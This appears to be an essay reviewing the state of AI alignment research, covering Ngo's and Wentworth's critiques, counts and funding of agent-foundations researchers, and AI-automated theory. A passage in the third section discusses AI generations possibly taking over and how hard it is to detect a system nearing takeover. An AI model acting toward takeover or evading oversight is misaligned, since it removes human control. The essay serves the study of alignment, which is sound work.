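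Evidence from current models is only partly encouraging. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures including how well they follow their specifications. But the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. The 2026 essay *How hard a problem is alignment?* explains why some earlier concerns do not apply to language models and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done. It still forecasts that researchers are not on track to finish in time.

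Some optimists expect AI systems to do much of the remaining alignment work. They argue that an aligned model can help train a successor only slightly smarter than itself. For most of its training, the successor will be less capable than its supervisor, so the supervisor can establish good values early. The successor can then help train the next model. If each generation independently had a 95 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that ten consecutive generations were all aligned would be about 60 percent. Developers could improve these odds by repairing any failures they noticed.

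Ngo doubts that they would. In a discussion of *What just happened?*, a researcher who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight described a plan of this kind, which required that no generation of AI take over. Ngo objected that developers can't reliably tell how close a system is to taking over, so the plan could seem to be working until it failed. He preferred to ask whether an AI gains more power for itself than people gain by using it. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein similarly doubted that tests could show that a very capable system was safe. A decade of successful tests on weaker systems makes the prosaic approach more credible but doesn't settle that doubt.

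### Ngo's reply to the vindication argument

Ngo called the change only a "partial paradigm shift" because he accepts Christiano's prediction but not his research strategy. By Ngo's account, Christiano was arguing against people who thought nobody could do meaningful alignment work before knowing more about powerful AI, and against others who thought nobody could align prosaic AGI at all. Either belief could justify building AGI oneself, the first to have something to study and the second to replace an approach that could not be made safe.

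Christiano wanted to avoid both conclusions, but he presented prosaic alignment as an alternative to understanding intelligence. Ngo thinks Christiano and MIRI both assumed that such understanding would be useful mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch. They overlooked the possibility that a company would build AGI from neural networks without understanding intelligence, and that researchers would use a theory of agents to align it.

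Ngo also thinks the theory behind prosaic alignment had little influence on the engineering. Christiano's best-known proposal, iterated amplification, started from the idea that an AI trained to imitate people might be safe, and that many such AIs working together could therefore be both safe and highly capable. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that this hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the imitators. Meanwhile, Christiano and his colleagues worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. They used it because it performed better than imitation alone. Ngo thinks a far-sighted team that cared only about making AI more capable would have pursued much the same projects.

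If he is right, InstructGPT is good evidence that human feedback makes models more useful but only weak evidence that it would keep a superintelligence safe. But Ngo's conclusion about strategy depends on whether a better strategy was available. In discussions of his posts, one critic suggested that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI would always have led some people to race towards it. Another had the impression that not much had come out of agent foundations, which makes it doubtful that more theorists would have helped.

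Ngo's best evidence for the older approach supports its concepts rather than its theorems. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo 2026) argues that alignment researchers' ideas have described language models better than those of mainstream machine-learning researchers. The mainstream researchers were used to specifying an agent's goal as a numerical reward, so even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language did not fit the way they thought about AI. Situational awareness did not fit either. They have since adopted both ideas, though Ngo thinks most of them would give confused answers if asked why an AI follows instructions.

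This supports MIRI's belief that people can work out useful concepts before they have a machine to apply them to. It supports the formal agenda much less, because neither example depends on Löb's theorem or a new decision theory. Ngo doubts the value of one of MIRI's formal papers, on why agents with very different goals would seek similar means. He thinks MIRI wrote it partly to make the idea acceptable to machine-learning researchers, and that MIRI's other research was more useful.

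### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024 John Wentworth published a harsher judgement of the whole field, *The Field of AI Alignment*. He had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster, but he wrote that this hope was "basically dead". He thought most researchers chose easy problems over problems that might decide whether humanity survives, and he compared them to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

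Wentworth took this claim mostly for granted, linked to arguments for it elsewhere, and tried to explain how the situation had arisen. His main explanation was selection, which he illustrated with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting an AI to report what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge a claim. He has some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

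Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems. Each year, half of those on hard problems leave, but only a tenth of those on easy ones do. After three years, about 6 people remain on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from 50 to about 15 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter.

Wentworth thought psychology and company interests made the effect stronger. He argued that people who see no way to begin on a hard problem turn to an easier one and justify the choice afterwards, and that the head of an AI company who wants to race towards AGI will favour whichever theory of safety seems to allow it. He also blamed recruitment through student clubs devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He estimated that the core problems require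 roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and he wanted to recruit people at that level into a community mostly separate from the existing field.

One later reviewer considered Wentworth's post unhelpful on balance. The reviewer pointed out that the field, including many agent-foundations approaches, was growing every year, and said Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in the MATS training programme. The reviewer also thought much of what he criticised was a sensible preference for problems people could make progress on. Another reviewer found his account of avoidance insightful, but thought researchers with good judgement could also do great work by following their curiosity.

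Even people sympathetic to theory had reservations. Wentworth had praised ILIAD, a theory conference, as a place where people were making progress on hard problems. One of its organisers shared some of his concerns but was uncomfortable with the conference's part in a "culture war" and considered research on debate vitally important. Another commenter recalled that when GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote a story about unicorns, nobody knew whether this was a first step towards AGI or a passing amusement. It may be just as hard to tell which of today's easy problems will matter, and Wentworth conceded that his selection model was compatible with the easy problems being the right ones.

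His model still helps explain the prosaic turn, because in it a field can abandon hard problems without any result discrediting the methods used on them. But Alice's experience is some evidence about those methods. If many people like her independently found no way forward, that would be a reason to doubt their tools. Other researchers would rarely hear about it, because people who make no progress have little to publish.

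A commenter once on MIRI's payroll thought Wentworth had left out MIRI's own influence. The commenter argued that when MIRI, the institute behind the agenda, "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed, and that its extreme pessimism also discouraged people from trying. The commenter considered the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment. They thought MIRI had made important progress but could have done much more, and that it fell short partly because it engaged too little with earlier research and was poorly organised.

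This account plausibly explains how one institution's decision could affect a whole field. It also means that some people lost confidence for a poor reason, because the failure MIRI admitted in 2020 and its later pessimism about every approach were not specific findings against the mathematics of agents.

### Who continued the work

Ngo says MIRI's former agent-foundations team is still producing "great thinking". Garrabrant and colleagues have published work on factored space models, which follow on from finite factored sets. Demski has continued to write about trust between agents and about condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts.

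The yearly surveys give the best available counts of researchers, but these counts are rough. For the 2025 edition, the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The 2024 edition also recorded publicly announced funding.

| Line of work | Full-time researchers, 2024 | Announced funding, 2023–2024 | Full-time researchers, 2025 | Outputs counted, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
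| General agent foundations (in 2024, Alex Altair's group) | 2 | $60,000 | Not stated | 10 |
| Tiling agents | Not listed | Not listed | 1–10 | 4 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | $123,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Formal models of corrigibility | 1–10 | Unknown | 1–10 | 10 |
| Natural abstraction | 1–10 | None recorded | 1–10 | 10 |
| ARC's work on predicting networks | 1–10 | $1.7 million | 1–10 | 5 |

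Excluding ARC, the estimates for 2025 add up to between 6 and 33 people. The survey also lists eight people under general agent foundations, two of whom are also listed under other lines of work in the table. If the other six work full-time, the total is between 12 and 39. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", the repeated adjustment of models during and after training. Theorists would then make up between 2 and 7 percent of the combined group.

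The prosaic side has grown very quickly. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gave 300 as a plausible, generous estimate of the number of full-time technical safety researchers in the world soon after ChatGPT's release. Theory has probably grown too, since Garrabrant's average for MIRI was only about four researchers. The comparison is loose because his figure covers one institution and a narrower subject, but there is no sign of a collapse in the number of theorists.

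The surveys cannot show how fast theory grew from year to year. *Methodology*, which explains how the 2025 edition was compiled, gives growth of about 20 percent a year for the whole field. That edition contains around 800 links, up from 300 in 2024, partly because its compilers looked harder. They also stopped collecting public funding figures, so readers cannot use it to check whether the small sums in the table have increased.

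Most of these researchers do not share an employer. Altair's group, Dovetail, has run a fellowship for newcomers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, two British government bodies and Coefficient Giving fund Kosoy's agenda. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is now supporting work in a tradition that its advisers doubted in 2016. ACS, the Prague group that had struggled for money, reported that its funding increased in 2026 and that it was growing.

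Some theoretical work has also moved closer to prosaic alignment. Britain's AI Security Institute has 5 to 10 people trying to prove that methods such as debate would work if developers had enough data, training time and computing power. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had criticised long-run guarantees of this kind in MIRI's work, but these would apply to a method that developers could use on language models.

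### A dying school or a small one

Kuhn wrote that older schools gradually disappear when a new approach attracts most of the next generation, so recruitment is a better test of a school's survival than size. By that test, agent foundations survives, though it is small. *Theory*, the survey's page on this area, counts 14 papers on agent foundations and tiling for 2025, and several current authors never belonged to MIRI's team. Hutter's participation suggests that the problem of embedded agents also interests an established academic. Theorists still criticise one another's proposals in detail, which people rarely do in a subject they have given up on.

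But parts of the school are fragile. The survey names only Demski under tiling agents, though other people wrote two of the four items listed there. A 2024 agenda that aimed to give an AI a completely formal goal, and had $55,000 in announced funding, no longer appears among the theory agendas for 2025.

The commenter who had worked with MIRI wanted a sturdier community with its own organisations, conferences, training and perhaps journals. It would combine mathematical theory with experiments that test theorists' hypotheses. These experiments could give theorists some of the feedback that prosaic researchers already have, and would make it easier to tell whether the school was making progress or merely surviving.

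### AI systems as theorists

AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026, so a small group of theorists may soon be able to do the work of a much larger one. Some problems in agent foundations are already precise enough for such systems, such as finding an explicit proof length beyond which two bounded FairBots will cooperate. Theorists could check an answer in Lean, as Duclaux and colleagues did with their own results.

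Researchers have written more about automating alignment research in general than about automating agent foundations. Arb Research lists several such discussions from 2025, including Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving's case study of interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks). It also reports that leaders of three AI companies expected AI research to be fully automated at dates between mid-2027 and 2035. *How hard a problem is alignment?* opposes leaving AGI to align itself without supervision, and recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

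Faster proofs will help less if finding the right definitions is the bottleneck. If theorists spend four fifths of their time looking for definitions and one fifth proving theorems, an AI that proved every theorem instantly would make their work only 1.25 times as fast. The gain could be larger if proofs also helped people choose definitions. Soares and colleagues found the flaws in utility indifference by working out its consequences, and an AI might do the same for hundreds of proposals in a day. People would still have to decide whether a surviving definition captured what they meant by corrigibility.

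No AI system appears to have solved any of the agenda's central problems. Arb Research's survey names only human authors for the 2025 papers it lists on agent foundations and tiling. It also lists an essay by Emmett Shear that credits Anthropic's model Sonnet 3.7 as co-author, but that essay belongs to work on fitting AI to human practices and institutions. The successes in mathematics are too recent for the lack of AI solutions here to mean much. Over the next few years, AI systems could give a better indication of what held agent foundations back. If they quickly solve the precisely stated problems while the basic concepts remain as unclear as they are now, a shortage of theorists was probably not the main obstacle.
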